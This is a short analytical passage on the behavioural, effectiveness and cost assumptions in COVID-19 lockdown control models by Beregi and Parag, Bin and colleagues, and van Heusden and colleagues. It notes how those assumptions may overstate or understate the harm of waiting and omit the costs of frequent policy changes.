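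### Assumptions about behaviour, effects and costs

In most of these simulations, people change their behaviour only when the rules change. Evidence from the first German wave and from Britain in March 2020 suggests that people also cut their contacts before restrictions required it. If they do so whenever cases rise, infections will grow more slowly than 2^(d/D) implies, and the models will overstate the harm from waiting. Fatigue has the opposite effect. Beregi and Parag note that frequent policy changes might reduce compliance, an effect their model leaves out.

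The models also assume that the strictest measures are strong enough to stop the spread. Full lockdown cuts transmission by 80% in Beregi and Parag's model and by 82.5% in Bin and colleagues' main simulations, while van Heusden and colleagues assume that maximum restrictions always suffice. Most of Beregi and Parag's simulations also assume that the average effect of each level of restrictions is known exactly. In the German evaluations described earlier, the effects of individual measures were hard to establish even years later, though the effect of a package such as a full lockdown is easier to assess.

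Cost assumptions are the least certain. Beregi and Parag made lockdown 15 times as costly as social distancing to separate the two clearly, although some studies put the ratio at five or six. They also chose the weight on deviations from the target to make the algorithm perform well, not to measure the harm from infections. van Heusden and colleagues added up restrictions without assigning them an economic cost.

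Beregi and Parag's formula also omits the cost of changing restrictions. A restaurant that opens and closes repeatedly has to rehire staff and may throw away food, so a month of alternating weeks can cost it more than two weeks of continuous closure. Including such costs would favour rules that change restrictions less often, even if infections fluctuate more under those rules.
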